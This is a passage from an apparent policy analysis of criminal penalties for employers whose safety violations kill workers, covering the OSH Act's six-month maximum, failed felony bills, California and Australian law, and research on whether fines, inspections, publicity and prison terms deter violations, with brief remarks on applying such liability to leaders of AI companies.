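At the 2009 hearing, Lawrence Halprin gave the most detailed argument against a felony. He was a lawyer who had advised and defended employers on workplace safety for much of the previous 30 years, though he said he was speaking for himself. His main objection was that OSHA's standards were too unclear to justify heavier punishment. They fill a thousand pages of the federal code, and OSHA has issued thousands more pages of guidance. Halprin thought no small employer could master all this, and even a large,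 diligent company could not comply with every rule. He also said OSHA reinterpreted its rules in ways nobody had expected when it wrote them.

He gave the example of a well-run site where inspectors checked chemical safety thoroughly and found nothing wrong. They then searched the company's records of work in confined spaces and cited the company because one entry did not name an attendant. The complaint about inspections is fair, but such a paperwork error would not be a felony under any of the bills, which all required a worker to die or, in later versions, suffer a serious injury.

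Halprin's objection is stronger against the later bills because they replaced "willful" with "knowing". If an employer misunderstands an ambiguous standard and a worker dies, his mistake may mean the violation was not willful. But the same mistake might not be a defence to a charge that requires only that he knew the facts. The sponsors were therefore proposing a much longer sentence for a crime that would be easier to commit by mistake.

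Halprin also argued that the existing penalty was frightening enough. He said six months in jail would be "a terrible and inconceivable outcome" for the typical executive. He may well be right about how executives feel, but the typical executive does not count as an employer and so does not face that outcome. Halprin did not address this in his testimony, where he described the penalty as applying to "an employer or responsible corporate officer".

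Finally, he argued that longer sentences would do little to reduce the number of deaths at work. In recent years, OSHA had referred at most 12 cases a year to prosecutors, equivalent to about 0.2% of the roughly 5,600 annual deaths. About 60% of those deaths involved violence or transport accidents, which he said ordinary safety programmes could not prevent.

When Miller asked about the 0.2% figure, the former prosecutor David Uhlmann blamed prosecutors' reluctance to charge misdemeanours. If he was right, making the offence a felony would lead to more referrals. Halprin's calculation also counts only the employers whom prosecutors might charge. If a longer sentence deters violations, most of its effect will be on employers who comply and never come to a prosecutor's attention.

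The committee's senior Republican, Howard McKeon, was more concerned about cooperation. He said a "gotcha" approach would lead employers to contest more citations and file more lawsuits, and would protect workers less well than helping companies fix problems. This is plausible, because an executive who might face ten years in prison has a strong reason to fight a citation that could be used against him. Jonathan Snare, speaking for a coalition of employers, made a similar case for cooperation in *Hearing on the Miner Safety and Health Act of 2010* (Snare 2010).

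As evidence, McKeon cited OSHA figures showing that deaths had fallen by 14% since 2001 and rates of injury and illness by 21%. OSHA had worked closely with businesses in those years, but he did not show that this had caused the improvement. The figures are even weaker evidence about the effect of making the offence a felony, because the maximum sentence did not change during that period.

Uhlmann agreed that OSHA should help companies comply before they broke the law, but he said some would never pay for the kind of advice Halprin sold and would respond only to a credible threat of enforcement. In his written testimony, *Keeping America's Promise of a Safe Work Place*, he added that companies that spend money on safety should not be at a disadvantage against competitors who save money by ignoring it. He cited a Senate staff report that put OSHA's median penalty for a death at $3,675 in fiscal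 2007. He argued that environmental charges could not make up for weak safety penalties, because only 9% of workplace deaths in 2007 involved harmful substances or environments.

The sponsors' most memorable arguments were about fairness. Miller pointed out that harassing certain animals could bring twice as much prison time as killing a worker. Uhlmann said that shooting a deer without a permit and taking it across a state line was a five-year felony. These comparisons are a good reason to call the six-month maximum unjust, but they do not show that a longer sentence would prevent deaths.

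The proposed longer maximum sentence would not have made it easier to prosecute the case described by the hearing's first witness, Becky Foster. Her stepson Jeremy was 19 when he died working for a timber company. OSHA proposed a $4,500 fine for a serious violation, and the family later read in a newspaper that OSHA had reduced the amount. Uhlmann acknowledged that prosecutors would have found it difficult to bring a criminal case because OSHA had not classed the violation as willful.

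The two sides were closer on the worst cases. McKeon said that 17 years "probably wasn't enough" for Elias. Halprin said he could accept heavier criminal penalties if Congress first limited them to conduct as bad as aiming a gun at an employee and pulling the trigger. That crime would have been much narrower than the existing offence, and Halprin did not define it in legal terms. The sponsors instead broadened the offence, and the record does not show whether a narrower bill would have won any Republican votes.

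### Why the bills failed

Republican control of Congress explains why the first versions failed, but not why all the later ones did. Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2009 and 2010, but the only bill to leave committee was the one about mines. They held all three again in 2021 and 2022. When sponsors reintroduced the Protecting America's Workers Act after that, HIPAA Journal reported that it had never advanced out of committee.

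Part of the reason is that most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and by July 2010 Senate Democrats no longer had 60. According to ISHN's *OSHA and MSHA reforms passed in House Committee on Education and Labor*, the Senate had not yet taken up its own version of the mine bill, and efforts to win some bipartisan support were continuing.

The sponsors have made little progress with Republicans since. The 2004 bill had 14 Senate sponsors, all Democrats. The 2026 bill has 13, all Democrats except Sanders, an independent, according to *Sanders, Baldwin Introduce Legislation to Finally Update Half-Century-Old Workplace Safety Laws*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But penalties have risen under divided government before. In 1990 a Democratic Congress passed the sevenfold increase in the civil maximum, and a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed it.

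The effect of business opposition is harder to measure. Several groups wrote to the committee in May 2009 to oppose Woolsey's bill, and Snare's coalition included employers and associations from every type of industry. After the committee approved the mine bill, ISHN's *Opposition mobilizes to OSHA reform passage* (2010) reported that opponents were organising. Their lobbying probably strengthened Republican resistance, but the committee divided largely by party, so its votes do not show how much difference the lobbying made.

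Another explanation is that the sponsors asked for too much at once. H.R. 3036 has 26 sections after its title, and only one concerns criminal penalties. Others would extend OSHA's protection to 8.1 million state and local government employees, strengthen whistleblowers' rights and make employers fix serious hazards while they contest a citation. A legislator could want longer prison sentences and still oppose the bill because of its other provisions.

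The votes in 2010 are a limited test of this explanation. Safety+Health's *House Dems load up, push through, mine legislation* reports that Republicans on the committee objected to several parts of the mine bill, including its changes to the OSH Act's whistleblower protections and penalties. They tried to replace the whole bill or remove some of its provisions. The House Education and Labor Committee's *H.R. 5663* (2010) records three Republican amendments, each of which lost by 17 votes to 30. The committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 17.

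Republicans opposed the penalties themselves, not only the combination of the two subjects, so a separate felony bill would probably have met much the same resistance. This is a guess, because Congress has never voted on the longer sentence alone. Combining the subjects may even have helped, since the only felony proposal to get through a committee was attached to a response to 29 deaths in a mine.

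The twenty attempts also involved less effort than the number suggests. Sponsors introduced both of the latest bills on Workers' Memorial Day, in a Congress controlled by Republicans, and may have meant them partly to show what Democrats would do with a majority. The official record of U.S. Congress' *Protecting America's Workers Act* (2026) lists no action after its referral to committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

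In July 2026 the House committee responsible for H.R. 3036 voted 18 to 15, along party lines, for a bill to stop OSHA from setting a national standard on extreme heat, as Common Dreams' *Amid Deadly Temperatures, GOP Advances Bill to Ban Federal Heat Protections* reported. Because the death offence depends on OSHA's standards, that bill would make it harder to prosecute an employer whose worker died of heat.

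### Planning to raise a low penalty later

Legislators sometimes accept a weak penalty because they expect to strengthen it once the need is clear, but the history of the OSH Act is a warning against relying on this. Senator Muskie called the Act's penalties inadequate before it passed. Supporters of a felony could later point to the Times's findings, testimony from former prosecutors and a mine disaster, but they did not get a vote in the full House or Senate. Someone might reasonably propose starting with a weak penalty for the leaders of frontier AI developers, whose conduct has a much shorter record than that of builders and manufacturers, but there would be a similar risk that Congress never strengthens it.

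Once Congress allowed the maximum civil penalty to be adjusted for inflation, it could rise without a new law. A prison term can't be tied to a price index, but a legislature could write a longer term into the original law and have it take effect later. Opponents would then need a majority to stop the increase, instead of supporters needing one to pass it, as they have under the OSH Act. However, opponents might block the original law over this provision.

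## Places that raised the penalty

Congress never voted on a longer sentence. States that run their own workplace safety programmes can set heavier criminal penalties themselves, but few have. *Preventing Death and Injury on the Job* (McCluskey, McGarity and colleagues, 2016) reports that many of these states still use the limits Congress wrote in 1970.

California is an exception because, since 1999, its version of the offence of willfully causing a worker's death through a safety violation can be charged as a felony. Its record since then is a test of two claims behind the federal bills, that a higher maximum leads to more prosecutions and prevents deaths.

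### California's felony option

California made willful safety violations that kill workers a crime in 1973. The maximum fine for a first conviction was $10,000, the same as in the federal OSH Act, until the state raised it to $70,000 in 1991, according to Legislative Intent Service's *Labor Code Section 6425* (2018). The maximum jail term was probably six months, as in the federal act.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 1127* (1999) lets prosecutors charge the offence as a misdemeanour, with up to a year in county jail, or as a felony, with 16 months, two years or three years in state prison.

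| | Federal death offence | California since the 1999 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can commit it | An employer | An employer, or an employee who manages the work, the workplace or other employees |
| Harm to an employee | Death | Death, or permanent or prolonged impairment of the body |
| Maximum prison term, first conviction | Six months | Three years |
| Maximum prison term after an earlier conviction | One year | Four years, if the new violation comes within seven years |
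| Ordinary limit on a company's fine, first conviction | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

The California offence would have covered a superintendent like Bruce Shear. Managers in California can also be charged with a separate misdemeanour, which was available to prosecutors before the 1999 law created the felony. A supervisor or company officer commits the misdemeanour by knowingly or negligently breaking a safety standard, if the violation counts as "serious". Nobody has to be hurt, and the maximum is six months in jail.

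*Now We're Talking* (2003), a blog post on workplace safety, describes one of the first cases under the new law. In February 2001 Enrique Araisa, 29, was trying to fix a pump in a manure pit when gas overcame him, and he fell in and drowned. Jose Alatorre, 22, tried to rescue him, fainted and died too.

*Business Owner and Job Foreman Each Go to Jail for Worker's Death*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned that the statute had "newly sharpened teeth" and that prosecutors would become more willing to use it.

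### Referrals and charges in California

The felony option cannot explain most of California's lead over the other state-run programmes in prosecutions from 1982 to 2002, because the state did not have the option for most of that period.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, also has a Bureau of Investigations that looks only for crimes. Unlike federal officials, the bureau must investigate every death involving a safety violation and send the case to a prosecutor unless it finds the evidence insufficient.

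Cal/OSHA's Bureau of Investigations refers more cases than OSHA does, relative to the number of workers. OSHA made 88 referrals from 2006 to 2013, or 11 a year, according to McCluskey and colleagues. The bureau made 31 from 2019 to 2022, or about eight a year, in California alone, which has nearly 20 million workers. Cal/OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of the Bureau of Investigations* shows that the numbers since then are still small.

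| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 258 | 265 | 282 |
| Cases referred to prosecutors | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Cases in which prosecutors took action | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The last row includes civil charges and other remedial action, so prosecutors brought criminal charges in at most 11 of the bureau's cases over three years. Some of those cases came from earlier referrals, because prosecutors can take years to file charges.

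The only conviction the bureau highlighted in 2024 was that of Warren Lee, the owner of Value Plus Global. In December 2018 one of his workers stood on the raised forks of a forklift to reach a shelf, fell about 13 feet and died. The bureau referred the case more than four years later. In February 2024 Lee pleaded no contest to a misdemeanour count of the offence, and the judge sentenced him to six months' probation, fines and restitution. The threat of a felony may have encouraged him to plead, but he received no more jail time than many federal defendants do.

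The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) helps explain why there are so few cases. From 2019 to 2022, Cal/OSHA's Bureau of Investigations closed 1,800 cases without a referral and referred only 1.7% of the cases it completed. That rate is somewhat misleading because the bureau closed many COVID-19 death cases in 2022, as Cal/OSHA's *Bureau of Investigations (BOI) Report 2023* notes. But even without 2022, the rate would be under 3%.

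Many of these deaths were probably not crimes. In 170 of the 205 cases the bureau closed in 2024, inspectors had not issued a serious citation connected to the accident. A low referral rate alone therefore does not show that the bureau is ignoring crimes.

The bureau's decision not to refer one case the auditor examined is harder to defend. An employer had not tested a fuel tank for leftover gas, and the tank exploded and killed a worker. Cal/OSHA found a willful violation that had contributed to the death, and the finding stood after the employer's appeal and a settlement. The inspector thought the bureau should have referred the case. The bureau recorded only "insufficient evidence" as its reason for not doing so.

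The bureau had three field investigators for the whole state from 2020 to 2022, although it handled hundreds of cases a year. It filled 11 positions in 2024, and its referrals rose from four to eight. The maximum sentence had not changed, so the extra staff are a more likely reason for the increase than the penalty. But this is only one year, and two of the eight referrals concerned farms where the same gunman had killed workers.

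Staff shortages can also make a broader offence less useful. California's felony covers lasting injuries, as the federal reform bills would. In 2024 the bureau received 2,033 reports of accidents that had seriously injured fewer than five workers. It opened six investigations of such accidents and referred one to prosecutors. The California State Auditor checked four non-fatal accidents that the bureau was required to review, with injuries including amputations, and found no evidence that the bureau had seen any of them. The bureau had no access to the inspectors' database and relied on local offices to report such cases.

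Higher maximum fines had a similarly limited effect. Cal/OSHA's average fine for a serious violation was $8,800 in 2023, compared with $3,600 nationally. But its average fine per inspection was $5,900, compared with $8,900 nationally, because its inspectors found fewer serious violations. Other states may have different hazards, but Cal/OSHA's leaders agreed that the low number of serious violations was concerning. Nearly a third of the agency's positions were vacant in fiscal 2023–24.

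The agency sometimes protected the evidence of a crime in a settlement. After one accident, it accepted a much lower fine to keep a willful violation on the record and avoid a hearing. OSHA did the reverse after Patrick Walters's death.

An opinion column in WorkCompCentral says the staff shortage also led the state to drop its case over the death of a worker named Ramirez in a cement mixer. After pressure from his family and reporting by *The Sacramento Bee*, officials revived the case hours before the time limit for charges expired.

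In 2026, California legislators introduced Assembly Bill 2321, which would move criminal investigations of deaths and permanent total disabilities from Cal/OSHA to prosecutors, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bill would address a problem with investigations that the longer prison sentence did not.

California's experience shows that a state can raise the maximum sixfold, include managers in the offence and still bring only a few cases a year. The felony option may still affect prosecutors' decisions. They might have brought even fewer cases without it, and a district attorney with strong evidence may well prefer to charge a felony.

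### Homicide charges in state courts

Prosecutors in every state can already seek a longer sentence by charging an employer with manslaughter or another general crime if his reckless or negligent conduct kills a worker. These crimes do not depend on OSHA's standards, so they can also apply to deadly hazards that no standard covers.

Edmund Godin ran a fireworks factory in Bridgewater, Massachusetts. Employees told him they were worried about the number of unfinished fireworks in one building, but he did nothing. On 30 March 1972 the building exploded with about 4,000 to 5,000 of them inside, and three workers died. A jury convicted Godin of involuntary manslaughter, and he received a state prison sentence. Prosecutors did not have to prove a willful breach of a safety standard or that Godin, rather than his company, was the employer.

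In the late 1970s and 1980s, prosecutors in at least eight states brought criminal charges over workers' deaths and injuries. Several courts then ruled that the OSH Act preempted these cases, meaning that federal law overrode the states' power to bring them.

A prosecutor quoted in a document in the Alaska Legislature's files objected that if an explosion killed both factory workers and a passer-by, a local prosecutor could charge the employer over the passer-by's death but not the workers' deaths. The employer might face up to 25 years in prison for killing the passer-by, but only six months under the OSH Act for killing a worker.

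Later courts rejected the earlier rulings. In *People v. Hegedus* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court held that OSHA protects employees as workers from particular job hazards, while state criminal law protects them as citizens. A state can therefore prosecute an employer under a criminal law that applies equally to everyone.

These decisions made long sentences possible again, but McCluskey and colleagues wrote in 2016 that only a few prosecutors in a handful of states actively pursued such cases. They called those prosecutors "remarkably successful", though their manual was meant to encourage more charges, and prosecutors who bring few cases can choose the strongest ones.

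The shortage of cases is good evidence that a high maximum penalty is not enough to bring about prosecutions. It is weaker evidence about what a higher maximum would do under the OSH Act, because local prosecutors may have no experience with workplace deaths and no inspectors of their own. Manslaughter can also be hard to prove when several people in a company shared the decisions that led to a death.

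Some offices have tried to build that experience. In Manhattan, Diana Florence specialised in construction fraud and safety cases. She told a lawyers' meeting in 2017 that workers could send her office photos of violations by phone as they happened, according to SHRM, an association for human resources managers. She also said that when a violation occurred, she wanted to see that the company followed the safety standards and that a rogue manager was to blame. So a company with a real safety programme had a better chance of avoiding charges.

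### Industrial manslaughter in Australia

Australian law goes much further than California's. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describes workplace manslaughter offences that he helped introduce there as a policy adviser. If negligence causes a death at work, the employer faces a fine in the tens of millions and its officers face up to 25 years in prison. That prison term is 50 times the maximum for a first conviction under the OSH Act.

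The offences also avoid two of the main obstacles to prosecuting executives in the United States. They apply to officers as well as employers, and they require negligence rather than a willful violation. A chief executive could be convicted even if he had not known about a particular breach. Prosecutors would still have to connect his own negligence to the death, which may be difficult in a company with many layers of management.

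Slabe uses the reform to show that legislatures can change the law on corporate harm, and the reform is good evidence for that. He gives no figures for prosecutions or deaths, so his account does not show that the longer sentence made workplaces safer. He also led the reform, which gives him a reason to think well of it. He thinks such offences rarely lead to convictions and are meant to change how companies behave.

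If he is right, a law that produces few convictions has not necessarily failed. Convictions may be rare because employers are taking more care, or because prosecutors are not enforcing the law. Only evidence about what employers do, or how many workers are hurt, could show which explanation is correct.

### Deaths in California before and after 1999

In a passage quoted by Patheos, The New York Times reported in 2003 that California's workplace death rate was "substantially lower" than the rest of the country's. Its series contrasted the state's many prosecutions with the federal record, so a reader might easily conclude that the prosecutions had saved lives.

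The trend at the time seemed to support this. California had 456 deaths at work in 2003, 5% fewer than the year before, while the national total rose slightly, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California Worker Deaths Down in 2003* (2004). The state's rate fell from an average of 3.3 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1998–2002 to 2.7 in 2003.

But the death rate had been falling long before the state introduced the felony. By an older count, it fell from 7.4 per 100,000 workers in 1980 to 4.1 in 1995. The two counts use different methods, so their levels are not directly comparable, but the 1999 law cannot have caused the earlier fall. Crediting the law with a later fall would require evidence that deaths fell faster after 1999 than they would have without it.

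A state's mix of industries also affects its death rate. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *2003 Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Fatality Rates* gives rates of 27.8 for mining, 10.3 for farming, forestry and fishing, 9.1 for construction, and 0.6 for education and health services.

At these rates, if five in every 100 California workers had moved from construction to education and health, the state's overall rate would have fallen by about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 workers, or roughly a sixth, even if no building site had become safer. The same problem affects comparisons between states, because a state with many miners and loggers will have a higher rate than one with many teachers and nurses, whatever its criminal law.

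The later figures are also hard to interpret. Workplace deaths in California reached a low of 326 in 2010, soon after a recession that had stopped a lot of construction. By 2022 they had risen to 504, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024). The felony was in force the whole time, so it did not keep deaths down on its own.

That increase does not prove the felony failed, either. California had more workers in 2022 than in 2010, and deaths might have risen further without the felony penalty. The bureau also had only three field investigators by then, so employers had little reason to expect prosecution. A heavier penalty might work better in a state that enforced it more often.

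The annual totals vary too much to show a modest effect. Deaths in California fell from 396 in 2013 to 344 in 2014, then rose to 388 in 2015, while the same felony law was in force throughout. A longer sentence that prevented 20 deaths a year would be well worth having, but its effect would be undetectable in totals that change by more than twice that number from one year to the next.

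## Whether larger penalties make workplaces safer

Studies that compare many workplaces can detect smaller effects than a single state's yearly death totals can. At a 2009 hearing of the House Education and Labor Committee, George Miller said that penalties must deter violations and not be a "mere cost of doing business". Howard McKeon replied that simply increasing them would not work. The studies partly support both men, but they concern inspections, fines and publicity, and none tests a longer prison term under the OSH Act.

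### The expected penalty

Miller's phrase fits a simple model of deterrence. An employer who weighs only gains and losses breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment (called certainty by researchers) multiplied by its size (severity). Deterring violations with larger gains takes a larger expected penalty, which will matter for AI firms.

From 1982 to 2002, OSHA concluded in 1,242 cases that a willful safety violation had killed a worker. At least one defendant went to prison in nine of those cases, or 0.7%. If one defendant in each of the nine had served the six-month maximum, the expected prison term would have been 1.3 days per case. The table shows how that figure changes with the maximum sentence and the probability of prison.

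| Maximum term | Chance of prison after a death | Expected term |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.7% | 1.3 days |
| Ten years | 0.7% | 26 days |
| Six months | 7% | 13 days |
| Ten years | 1.7% | 62 days |

In this model, doubling the odds of prison has the same effect as doubling the sentence, but the sentence is easier to raise. Congress could increase the maximum to ten years by passing one law. Multiplying the odds by ten would have required courts to imprison someone in 90 cases, and prosecutors pursued only 51.

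The expected terms in the table apply only after a worker has died. An employer who leaves a trench unbraced can reasonably expect the walls to hold that day. Suppose one willful violation in a thousand kills someone (an invented figure, because nobody knows the real one). At the 1982 to 2002 odds, the expected term for each violation would be about two minutes under the six-month maximum and 38 minutes under a ten-year one. Neither would do much to deter an employer who reasoned this way.

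### How the maximum affects the odds

The last row of the table assumes that a harsher penalty would also make prosecution more likely. Prosecutors declined 68 of OSHA's 119 referrals, partly because the offence was a misdemeanour. Nine of the 51 cases they pursued, or nearly 18%, ended with someone in prison. If they had pursued all 119 because the offence was a felony, and the same share had ended in prison, the total would have been 21. The chance of prison would have risen from 0.7% to 1.7%, and the expected term under a ten-year maximum from 26 days to 62.

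This estimate is too high if some of the declined cases had weak evidence, and too low if making the offense a felony would have led OSHA to refer more cases.

A longer maximum could also lower the odds of punishment. Employers might contest more citations, as McKeon warned, and jurors might hesitate to convict a site boss of a serious felony for breaking a safety rule. Nobody has measured these effects under the OSH Act, so the 62-day figure is only an illustration.

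### What the model leaves out

Employers could not respond to the actual odds of prison before the New York Times published its count in 2003, because they did not know them. They had to guess, and some may have guessed too high. An owner who imagined a one-in-ten chance of six months in prison would have put his expected term at 18 days, not 1.3. Learning how few employers went to prison would have reassured him.

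*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) describes a survey in which Thornton and colleagues asked 233 manufacturing firms about penalties against other companies. Firms that could recall more examples were more likely to say they had acted to improve their environmental performance. This suggests that knowing about enforcement influences what firms do, but Thornton and colleagues cautioned that firms that already take the rules seriously may pay more attention to such news.

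The formal penalty is also only part of the punishment. An employer may have to pay lawyers, spend months preparing for a hearing and explain the case to customers and workers. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, used OSHA inspections and census records to estimate that plants fined more than $100 per worker had to pay new employees 4.4% more, apparently because the fines had damaged their reputation.

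Most of these omissions make the model understate deterrence, but one makes it overstate deterrence. The model treats the employer as one person, but in a large company the gain from a violation goes to the firm and its shareholders, while the manager who took the risk may have moved to another job before anyone is hurt.

### Fines that should be too small to work

Watson applied the same reasoning to ordinary OSHA fines. Suppose that fixing a hazard costs C and saves the employer B in sick leave and injury claims. An inspector comes with probability p, imposes a fine F and makes the employer fix the hazard anyway. It then pays to fix the hazard before any inspection if:

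C − B < F × p ÷ (1 − p)

In 2016 OSHA and the state-run programmes carried out about 75,000 inspections among 8 million workplaces, so p was just under 1%. The average fine is roughly $5,000. The right-hand side is then about $47, which means the threat of an average fine would persuade a purely calculating employer to spend about $47 more on safety than he expected to get back. OSHA concentrates on dangerous industries, so many employers face higher odds of inspection, but even at odds of one in ten the figure is only about $560.

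OSHA's fines were followed by large drops in injuries, although the reasoning above implies that they should make almost no difference. In *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (1993), Wayne Gray and John Scholz followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. After an inspection that led to a penalty, injuries at the plant fell by 22% over the next few years.

Injuries might fall after an inspection only because a bad year attracted the inspector and injuries then returned to normal. In *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, an earlier version of the paper, Gray and Scholz tested for this and for lasting differences between plants, and found that neither changed the result significantly. Only inspections with penalties appeared to reduce injuries.

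The 22% could come partly from repairs rather than from the penalties. Inspectors impose penalties when they find violations, which the employer then has to correct, while a plant that receives no penalty may have had little to correct. A study that only compares inspections with and without penalties cannot fully separate the two effects.

A better test is to compare larger fines with small ones. Gray and Scholz (1991) did this in *Analyzing the Equity and Efficiency of OSHA Enforcement* and found that small penalties reduced injuries as much as larger ones and took much less inspection time. This held both for the employers who were punished (specific deterrence) and for other employers (general deterrence). What inspectors did during a visit mattered more than the size of the penalty. Visits in which they checked only the injury records did not reduce injuries, while health inspections,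 which tend to be more thorough, did.

This is the most direct evidence for McKeon's claim that simply raising penalties does not work. But the maximum fine for a willful violation was $10,000 in those years, so the study could only compare small fines with slightly larger ones. It could not show the effect of today's maximum fine, $165,514, or of a prison term. Later evidence is mixed. Watson cites a 2010 study by Haviland and colleagues in which higher fines were associated with greater improvements in safety.

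### Why a small fine might matter

If employers do not respond to the expected cost of a fine, something else must explain the drop in injuries. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) discuss three possibilities. An inspection might raise a profit-seeking employer's estimate of the chance that OSHA will return, remind managers of their legal and moral duties, or draw their attention to a problem they had overlooked because they cannot concentrate on everything at once.

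A penalty that works by reminding or surprising managers only has to be large enough for them to notice. If employers are instead calculating their losses, a larger fine should work better, and an unexpectedly small one might make them less careful. The 1991 result fits attention and reminders better than calculation.

Watson's findings also suggest that many employers overlook hazards that would be worth fixing. The study linked surprise inspections to census data and matched fined plants with similar plants that were not fined. After fines below $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5% and the chance of closure fell by half. After higher fines, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%.

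A fine would be unlikely to make a business healthier if its managers had already weighed every hazard correctly. Watson's explanation is that the low fines tended to involve cheap fixes that benefited the plant, such as washing clothes contaminated with lead, while the high fines involved expensive ones. The study measured jobs, pay and plant survival, not injuries, so it does not show whether the high fines made workers safer. It does show that heavy penalties may harm the workers they are supposed to protect, some of whom could lose their jobs if the plant closes.

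### Inspections chosen at random

Choosing workplaces at random is the best way to rule out the possibility that inspectors are drawn to dangerous ones, and California's inspectors did this for some of their visits. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

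Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. This evidence that inspections themselves prevent injuries is stronger than that from the earlier studies, and the findings also counter the common complaint that inspections destroy jobs.

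Workplaces were selected for inspection at random, but any fine still depended on what the inspector found. The 9% is therefore an average over inspections with and without penalties. It cannot be compared directly with Gray and Scholz's 22%, which came from penalised plants, and it does not show how the benefit would change if fines were higher or there were none.

More inspections also have a limited effect. In *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries*, Scholz and Gray (1990) estimated that 10% more enforcement would reduce injuries by about 1% at large firms that OSHA often inspected. They later estimated that all of OSHA's enforcement together had reduced injuries in the plants they studied by about 2%. The effect on a penalised plant was large, but OSHA penalised few plants in any year.

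Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) later reached similar conclusions from a wider range of studies. For *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, they screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies. According to the Institute for Work & Health, where Emile Tompa worked, they found strong evidence that inspections with citations or penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. The first inspection of a workplace improved compliance much more than later ones.

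Tompa's team found no evidence that advisory visits, a form of the cooperation McKeon favoured, had an effect, though Tompa thought more extensive advice might work. The team also found moderate evidence that new safety laws did not reduce injuries. That result is weak evidence about penalties, because many of these laws made small changes in places that already had extensive rules, and some of the studies may have ended before the changes could have an effect.

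Tompa's team found that general deterrence from the chance of an inspection had a weaker effect than an actual penalty. A prison term for a rare crime would have to work mainly through general deterrence, because courts would imprison very few employers. Tompa suggested that regulators could strengthen general deterrence by telling the public which employers had broken the rules.

### Publicity instead of a larger fine

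In May 2009, OSHA's head office told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, who became head of OSHA later that year, called the approach "regulation by shaming".

Matthew Johnson, one of the researchers on the California study, used the threshold as a natural experiment. A company with a $41,000 penalty and one with a $39,000 penalty had probably committed similarly serious violations, but the company above the threshold was much more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so companies had no reason to negotiate for a penalty just below it, and Johnson found no sign that penalties bunched on either side. He then examined neighbouring workplaces in the same industry.

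*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about one company's safety violations, other companies complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single release did. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that violations fell by 73% at other companies within about three miles.

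The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. OSHA's regions followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. Johnson's 2017 draft put the equivalent of one press release at 40 inspections or more, rather than 210. Both estimates are large relative to the cost of writing a press release.

The improvement appeared only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to workers using the news to demand safer conditions, and employers acting to avoid a dispute. If so, the same press release might have little effect in a place or industry where workers have less bargaining power.

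The fines on either side of the threshold were nearly equal, so the difference must have come mostly from publicity. But the size of the fine still mattered to the policy, because only about 1% of inspections led to penalties large enough for a press release, the releases gave the amounts, and newspapers might not have covered a small fine.

A criminal conviction also attracts publicity, whether the maximum is six months or ten years. Prosecutors might therefore deter some employers by bringing more cases under the existing law and publicising them to local employers. A felony charge might get more coverage than a misdemeanour, but Johnson's study compared press releases about civil penalties, so it does not show how much the label would matter.

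### Corporate crime in general

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews research beyond workplace safety, covering 265 studies of offences from price-fixing to pollution. It sorts the results by type of measure, such as new laws, punishments, and regulatory policies like inspections.

Punishment had no consistent effect on offending. Across ten comparisons of companies, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.08, which was not statistically significant and would account for less than 1% of the variation in offending. Across eleven comparisons of individuals, the average correlation was 0.03. Only combinations of different measures had a consistent effect, and it was small, with correlations of about 0.1 for both companies and individuals.

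These averages do not prove that punishment fails. The plausible range for companies ran from slightly below zero to 0.18, so the effect could be modest or absent. Authorities also tend to punish the worst offenders most heavily, which can make punishment look useless or harmful in a study that compares companies at a single point in time. Only 6.9% of the results in the review concerned violations of the OSH Act, while nearly half concerned environmental crimes.

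But Simpson and colleagues found that non-experimental studies, and those without statistical controls for other differences between companies, tended to find more deterrence. A claim that punishment works is weaker if it depends on those studies.

The review's results on new laws bear more directly on raising a maximum sentence. Five comparisons of companies pointed to a tiny benefit that fell just short of statistical significance. Only two results came from following the same areas over time, and on average they showed no benefit. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a further analysis by much the same team, found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, though that result was inconsistent.

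### Asking managers what they would do

Simpson and colleagues' review also included vignette surveys, in which people read a short story about someone at a company who has a chance to break the law, then say how likely they would be to break it themselves. Researchers can randomly vary one detail, such as the chance of prison or the length of the sentence, to see whether the answers change. Prison terms are harder to vary in a field study.

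The weakness of these surveys is that respondents report what they think they would do, and the researcher may have just told them the odds of punishment. A real manager facing a deadline is not told the odds and may not even think of the decision as a crime.

In most of the comparisons Simpson and colleagues could make, studies based on people's own reports found more deterrence than studies based on official records. People may overstate how careful they would be, but official records include only discovered offences, so they can miss real changes in behaviour. Among studies of punishing individuals, experiments found less deterrence than other designs. Surveys therefore support the idea that managers care about punishment, but they are a poor guide to how much raising the maximum sentence from six months to ten years would change what managers do.

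### Why no study settles the question

The federal maximum for a first conviction has been six months since 1970, so researchers cannot compare deaths before and after a change. Prison sentences are also too rare to study the way Gray and Scholz studied fines. Their data covered thousands of plants, while only nine federal cases from 1982 to 2002 led to a prison sentence.

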